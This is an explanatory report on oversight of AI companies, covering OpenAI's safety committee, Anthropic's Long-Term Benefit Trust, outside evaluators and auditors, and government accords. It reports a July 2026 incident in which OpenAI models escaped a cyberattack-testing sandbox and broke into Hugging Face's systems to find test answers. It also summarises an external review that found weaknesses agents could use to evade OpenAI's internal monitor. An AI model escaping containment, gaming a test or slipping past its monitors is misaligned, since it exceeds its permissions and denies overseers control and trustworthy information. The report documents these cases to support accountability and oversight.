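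The Foundation could also make the committee less effective without changing its authority. The agreement names Kolter as the first chair but sets no minimum number of members, no terms of office and no limits on removing a member over a decision. Members of Meta's Oversight Board are protected from such removal. The committee also does not have to publish anything.

DeepMind's health panel and Axon's board had no outside official who could go to court on their behalf. Google could remove the Streams team from the panel's oversight with a few days' notice to hospitals. If OpenAI tried a similar change, it would have to notify a public official who had already spent a year studying its structure.

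Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring, welcomed the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, calling it "a critical foundational requirement". But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to impose its judgement in November 2023, but the outcome supports his conclusion. Directors who remember it have reason to doubt that they could win another open fight with management.

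The committee's power is narrower, which may make it easier to use. Employees threatened to leave when the board dismissed a popular chief executive without explanation. They would have less reason to leave over a release delayed by a month, particularly if the committee could point to a test the model had failed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that had opposed OpenAI in the restructuring, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire its own staff. He also thought the commitments could "just be the words on paper".

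### The agent incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this.

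The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but in this case the harm came from a model that was still in the laboratory. California's agreement lets the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers the company's actions on safety more generally. The members could therefore argue that they had authority over how OpenAI runs its tests. But a committee of part-time directors cannot approve each of the many tests a laboratory runs, as it can a release, which is a single decision known in advance.

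When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said its review was taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was also regularly briefing the committee's members on new controls that slowed research. OpenAI planned to discuss the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses risks from its models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its main account of the findings, does not mention the committee. It reports that in late May one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The committee probably did not know either, so Kolter would not have learned it from the board's papers, which he had a right to see. OpenAI promised clearer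 rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it, but did not say whether the committee would have a part in these decisions.

### The delay of Astra

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, that summer because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

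The company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it must do about them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements and released Astra in early September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

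This is the best candidate so far for a release that the committee delayed. OpenAI had a strong safety reason, accepted a real downside, and has a committee whose job is to decide such things. But in its August account, OpenAI presents the measures as its own and does not credit the committee. The members may have insisted on the delay, or management may have decided on it and briefed them afterwards.

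In 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or asked for changes, because its proceedings are confidential. A TechCrunch report that Sizov (2026) published in Ukrainian says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about his views.

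Some confidentiality is reasonable, since the committee's members discuss security weaknesses that attackers could use, but a yearly count of the releases they had delayed would reveal very little. Outsiders can debate how much the Oversight Board's rulings matter because the board publishes them. They can't judge OpenAI's committee in the same way, even though it has far more power over a far more consequential decision.

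### A critic joins

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee on 9 September 2026, a few days after Astra's release. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is also a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

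In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wanted developers to slow down where necessary and to share evidence about their safeguards. He wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

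Few companies have given a seat with real power to someone who publicly holds such views. If Christiano resigned in protest, people would notice. But he also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard because outsiders cannot verify what it does.

Christiano's appointment makes the committee somewhat more independent of the company's board because he, like Kolter, only observes that board and has no vote there. In late 2025 the committee's three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board, where they dealt with revenue and fundraising. They know the business well and must consider only the mission in all their committee work, but they might still have to halt a release that they had helped to plan as company directors.

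The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano meets Delaware's version of this condition. California's version requires a "current" director, which, read literally, means someone who was already on the board in October 2025. The difference is small, and an outsider new to the board was arguably a better choice than a sitting director who gave up one of two seats.

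After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they took their case to the committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, was addressed to the committee and two other groups.

### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI also has a purely advisory body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company announced the council on 14 October 2025, two months after parents in California sued it over the suicide of their teenage son, who had talked to ChatGPT at length. The council's eight members are mostly psychologists, psychiatrists and researchers who study how technology affects young people. They advise on what healthy AI use looks like, and OpenAI said from the start that it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

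On the day the council was announced, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had told the council in January that it was going ahead, and that the members had unanimously objected. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI had postponed the feature by the time the report came out, but still intended to release it.

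By the Journal's account, OpenAI clearly rejected the council's unanimous advice. The members did not resign together, unlike nine of Axon's advisers in 2022. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns and the company decided to concentrate on its main products. The council's objections may have added to those concerns, but OpenAI had gone ahead with the feature for weeks after hearing the objections.

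Kolter had told O'Brien that his committee's work included the effects of chatbots on mental health, so it could have taken up the same objections and blocked the feature. There is no public record that the council brought the matter to the committee, or that the two bodies are formally connected.

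## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five outsiders who elect most of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They can also replace these directors, who oversee the chief executive. The trustees have no vote on model releases or any other product decision, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release.

Directors chosen by the trust first made up a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026. They lost that majority five weeks later when one of them resigned, and the trustees had not filled the seat by late October.

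### Electing the people who decide

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, where Elon Musk offered so much that the directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he would run the company badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account.

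The law lets directors consider the public's interests, but the public cannot make them do so. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety, while Anthropic's directors may decide for themselves how to balance competing interests, so it matters a lot who elects them.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no claim on profits. The trustees have no financial stake in the company either. Anthropic gave them their power over directors in stages, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), which draws on the company's charter. The board then had five seats, so three votes made a majority.

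| Stage | Start | Directors the trust could elect | Votes they needed from other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic had raised $5 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Third | May 2027, or earlier if it had raised $6 billion | 3 | None |

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. In the first stage, the trust's one director can object but may lose by four votes to one. In the second, the trust's two directors have to persuade one more. In the third, the trust's directors can delay the release or dismiss the chief executive by themselves. But if they agree with the chief executive, the trustees can only replace those directors, and the model may already have been released by then.

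The design therefore suits long-term questions better than urgent ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than race to market.

Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust reached the third stage well ahead of schedule. The company later enlarged the board to seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

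### Choosing and informing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, with no limit on renewals. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, explain that short terms make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also make it easy for four trustees to drop a fifth who disagrees with them.

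Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected. Under the rights that Anthropic has described, only the directors can block such actions, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

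Anthropic also has to consult the trust before it changes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable a model is. The board makes the decision, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In February 2026 the company relaxed its commitment to pause work on a model it considered dangerous, saying it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The trustees could have advised against this change but had no vote on it. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

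### A majority for five weeks

The trust's early choices for the board included Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had chosen him, but loops infers that it was the trust, because shareholders had elected the remaining directors. In April Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority of the board.

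Kreps stepped down on 22 May. As the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston pointed out, this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Shareholders had elected Amodei, so only their directors could win a vote that split the two groups.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the board still had a vacancy in late October. There is no sign that a dispute caused it. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and it may be hard to recruit a director for a company about to go public. Still, the trustees went at least five months without the majority that Anthropic had spent years phasing in, when they could have restored it with one appointment.

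By January 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, joined OpenAI's safety committee after leaving the trust, but OpenAI had already decided the committee's main powers.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the more recent changes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January but left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, and Stubbs followed in October. They joined Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the five places was still empty when the company prepared its final prospectus in November.

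Cuéllar's move shows a limit to the trustees' independence. Trustees own no part of Anthropic, but one who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to please its management. Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust does not mention a waiting period before a trustee can join the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees' expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger.

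The trust's choice of directors supports this description, because none of the three serving in October had made a career in AI safety. But Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and deciding whether a drug is safe enough to sell resembles the board's hardest decisions more than most technical research does.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It kept the trust and its status as a public benefit corporation but gave its founders new voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special Class F share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose.

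| Board members in October 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects these seats now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% |
| Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital | Investors with preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% |
| Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
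| Vacant since Kreps left | The trust | The trust |

Outside investors lost the seat that Anthropic had reserved for them in 2023. The founders can fill all three shareholder seats if most of them agree. Otherwise, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

The trust kept its four seats, but the board's nominating committee can now refuse the trustees' choice for one of them, the "designated" director, and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trustees remove that director without alleging misconduct.

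The trust can fill three of the board's seven seats as it chooses and the founders control another three, so the designated director could decide any vote on which the two sides split. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. For the designated seat, this follows from the rule. The trustees can still replace their other three directors, but three votes out of seven are not enough to stop a release.

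The employees understand the company better than any trustee does, and some would be the first to notice a safety problem. Many also have a financial interest in the company's success. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note predicting that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than a company's social mission.

### The shareholder override

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust's founding documents allow three ways of changing its powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders can act without the trustees' consent, even to weaken or end the trust.

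Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large a majority stockholders needed to override the trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like". The objection is hard to answer without the number, because an override that needs 95% of the votes would hardly ever succeed, while one that needs 60% might require only a few large investors.

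The terms of the override were still secret in October 2026, when loops searched the company's charter for it and did not find it. loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also mentions a separate voting agreement, which was also unpublished and might restrict whom the trustees can elect. loops wanted the company to release both documents. The Oversight Board (2023) has published the agreement behind its own funding trust, so such a document need not be secret. Anthropic's registration statement appeared later that month and gave much more detail about the company's governance, including who elects which directors.

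In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that nobody was likely to get such a structure right on the first try. It therefore wanted an override so that it could correct mistakes even if the trustees refused. It made the override harder to use as the trust gained power, because it expected to have more experience by then and more at stake. The need to correct mistakes is a good reason to have an override, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

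Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the override is the best part of the design. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". He added that nobody had tested the arrangement. He and Reiter acknowledge in their paper that the threat of removal could make the trustees too timid.

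Fried spoke in June, before Anthropic's filing disclosed the founders' share. Since the listing, all the other voting shareholders together have had 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, hold shares with no vote on general matters. If the override counts ordinary votes, investors can no longer use it without the founders. The trustees would then have to worry less about Wall Street and more about the founders, two of whom run the company that the trust is supposed to keep to its mission.

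### Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and the dates

Fried and Reiter suggest that a failure at Ben & Jerry's can explain the override. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. They chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

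An override like Anthropic's would have let Unilever remove those directors early on. The timing makes it possible that Ben & Jerry's influenced the trust, which Anthropic completed in 2023. But Fried and Reiter infer the connection from the trust's design and cite no statement by its designers. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues mention Ben & Jerry's in their accounts of the trust. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

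They do not mention OpenAI either. Anthropic's founders included former OpenAI employees, who had seen from the inside how a nonprofit board controlled a business. That experience may have shaped what they wanted from their own company. OpenAI's November 2023 crisis cannot have shaped the trust's design, because the first version dates from 2021 and Anthropic had described the finished design, including the override, before the crisis began.

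The crisis could have influenced the changes Anthropic made for its listing, but the only link between them is that the changes came later. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on one of the trust's directors.

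## External red teams and outside auditors

Anthropic's trustees elect directors, while outside specialists, who have no vote, test the company's models. An advisory council can discuss anything the company is planning, but an outside review begins with one defined question, such as how much of its AI agents' activity a company monitors. The company gives a few specialists access for a set time, and they write a report.

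Hiring outsiders for a fixed-term review avoids some of the problems that Google and Axon had with their boards. Employees are unlikely to petition against a tester's political opinions, since testing is a job rather than an honour, and a review that ends on schedule doesn't have to be dissolved. But reviewers usually address only the question they were given. A team hired to test the software in Axon's Taser drone could have done so thoroughly without considering whether the drone belonged in a school.

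### Red teaming, evaluation and auditing

Red teamers try to make a system fail, for instance by getting a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Success gives the company a flaw to fix, but failure may only mean that the red teamers ran out of time. Evaluators measure what a system can do or how it tends to behave, usually on a fixed set of tasks so that they can compare models. Auditors check a company's claims and conduct against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It also requires deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

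Few outside reviews so far meet this definition, and much of what newspapers call auditing is evaluation or red teaming. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, once publicly clarified that it had never claimed to have audited anything.

In September 2023, OpenAI invited individual experts in fields from chemistry to law to join a Red Teaming Network. It paid the members, asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and called on them for particular projects, sometimes for only a few hours a year. The best-known reviewers in 2026 are organisations with their own staff and rules. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive their users. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. In the first half of 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed companies' assessments of their own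 risks.

### Who picks the reviewers and who pays

An AI company normally picks its own reviewers, because only the company can give them access, but it does not always pay them. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from people who work at the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. It also receives government money through a contract with the European AI Office and support from the UK institute.

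Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as in older industries. It also describes a policy for handling the conflicts of interest that can result. Evaluators who charge fees can afford to grow, but they have a reason to keep the client happy. Public funding removes that reason, although a government tester still needs the company's cooperation if no law gives it access. DeepMind's health panel had a fourth arrangement, in which the company supplied the money and the panel chose the security firm.

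In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company have embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The blogger Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and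 that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But Anthropic has publicly announced METR's access, so ending it would attract attention and probably require an explanation. This gives METR some protection, much as the threat of resignation gave Axon's advisers some influence. That protection depends on the public knowing about the access, and the public has not always known.

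METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with several companies, and a footnote describes the terms. Any company could leave the process without the public knowing. METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and held back some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

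### What reviewers may see and what they may print

Outside reviewers must protect the company secrets they see, which takes a good deal of organisation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. Staff who comment on AI companies must use only public information. These rules reassure companies, but they also mean that the outsiders who know most about a model often cannot take part in public debate about it.

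The company then reads the draft before publication. Two METR reviews from late 2026 show how much the terms can differ.

| | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, October 2026 | Anthropic's risks from automated research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much agent activity did the system cover, and could agents defeat it? | Was Anthropic's own risk assessment sound? |
| Access | Code, settings, internal documents and interviews with staff | A private version of the assessment and other unpublished data |
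| Company's right to cut | Anything OpenAI judged confidential or sensitive, "in its sole discretion" | Any non-public information |
| METR's right to discuss the cuts | None without OpenAI's agreement | It could say whether there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them |

Both companies could remove a lot of material. Anthropic's terms are still better for readers, who can at least learn whether a conclusion relies on material they aren't allowed to see.

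The Anthropic review also shows the value of private access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August assessment. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it sounded more certain than the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's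 early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would not have had the evidence METR used to reach that view.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish much more of their evidence. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are, in Cotra's view, too imprecise to confirm or refute, so it is too early to talk mainly of verifying them. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate the open questions as scientists do and show how they reached their answers. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell tough evaluators from friendly ones, which matters when companies choose their own evaluators. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, because evidence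 about a weak safeguard can help somebody exploit it.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The OpenAI review was a pilot that gave outsiders unusually deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at the company from 21 July to 11 August. They examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misalignment, or behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the two reviewers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

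They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version redacted by OpenAI, and the public got a much shorter account on 22 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief summary, though METR endorses every finding in that summary.

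The researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent traffic through one of OpenAI's main interfaces was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty either way. For the company's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2%. When the researchers arrived, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's staff had already spotted a fault that had probably left about a tenth of the eligible coding traffic unmonitored from May to July, and they fixed it during the visit. The researchers also found several weaknesses that an agent could have used to avoid the monitor, but they could not check whether any agent had done so.

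OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, from the same month, the company wrote that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes the clearest gap the researchers had reported. OpenAI was already expanding the system when they arrived, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway, but it also said that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards". Few of the councils described earlier received such an acknowledgment within three months of starting work.

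METR has not evaluated the fixes. The published findings concern the system on or before 21 July, so they were three months old by the time outsiders could read them. DeepMind's health panel checked on its own recommendations a year later. METR did something similar with OpenAI in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on the company's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up. A short return visit to check the monitoring fixes would take OpenAI little effort compared with the original three weeks.

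### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, two weeks before METR published those findings, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further detail.

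Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

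Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the messages or the policies they supposedly broke. A company that lets evaluators in needs to set and enforce rules about confidential material, but a rule about how people talk to evaluators can easily become a way to punish someone for what they said.

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident. They had planned two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice because the first data they received was too limited. Outsiders may not know which records exist, and an employee who fears dismissal could answer every question accurately without mentioning a record that nobody asked for.

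The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols for these pilots cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They appeared just over five weeks after the firings. Only the timing connects the two, and any company embedding outsiders would need some rule about whom they may talk to.

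### Auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary pledges on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented this approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

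The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them then agreed to do:

- By 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

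The companies are therefore to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit. This may be sensible if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be less independent when judging them. Each company also has its own standards, so two companies could both pass while promising very different things. Cotra's complaint about vague claims would apply to any standard so loose that a company could not fail it.

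Much about the auditors' independence is still undecided. In Anthropic's description, the September pledge was to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while the December list has only "an external auditor". A company could satisfy the December wording by hiring a firm that sells it other services or that has never tested an AI model. The deadline is for hiring the auditors, who have no date by which to finish, and a company could meet it without the public ever seeing a report. If the accord's organisers want the audits to persuade outsiders, they could start by requiring each company to publish its auditor's name, fee and terms of access.

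A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the White House, which may be awkward if it wants government contracts or favourable policy, but it breaks no law. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October. The task force would need technical staff, perhaps from CAISI, to judge the quality of an audit.

### What European law adds

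Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not itself require outsiders to do the testing.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions where a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or where a company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Under Article 92 of the act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission then chooses the reviewers, and the company cannot dismiss them for asking questions it dislikes.

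The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on subjects including security and external evaluation, according to a Euronews report cited by Bot Mutiny. The American accord calls for an auditor sooner and more plainly than Article 55 does, but European law is stronger when a company refuses, because a regulator can then demand access and penalize the company.

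### From Axon's board to an auditing institute

Miles Brundage, who is listed first on *Frontier AI Auditing*, was among those who resigned from Axon's ethics board. He was working at OpenAI at the time and later advised the company on its readiness for AGI. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025, which opened publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank trying to make third-party auditing of advanced AI "effective and universal". It aims to work out how auditing should be done and to give companies reasons to accept it.

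The lesson Brundage drew when he launched AVERI came from his time at OpenAI rather than from Axon. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief debuts new institute called AVERI*, he recalled learning there that companies were working out the norms of outside testing by themselves, with nobody forcing them to involve experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said. Under the kind of system he wants, an auditor would have access and a standard to apply, not just a promise of consultation as at Axon.

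This is good evidence that OpenAI influenced AVERI. It is plausible that Axon did too, and people carried over from one to the other, but there is no statement from Brundage confirming the influence.

His proposals since then have moved further from reviewing single products. In the April 2026 conversation *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in the AI laws of California and New York, and AVERI's case for auditing the organisation that builds a model as well as the model. The Hugging Face break-in three months later supported that case, because a test of finished products would have missed the internal model that did most of the damage.

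## How long these bodies last

Most of the earlier boards and councils had no agreed end date, unlike an outside audit, which ends when the auditors deliver their report. How long each lasted therefore depended largely on its sponsor and members. Fourteen of these bodies had at least some members from outside the company or government they served. Staff-only groups, such as Google's executive review council and the Pentagon's working council, differ because their members keep their jobs if the group closes.

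| Body | Start | End | Type of ending | Who appoints members | Binding power | Separate funding | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety board | Agreed by January 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Undisclosed | Reportedly, over AGI | None known | None |
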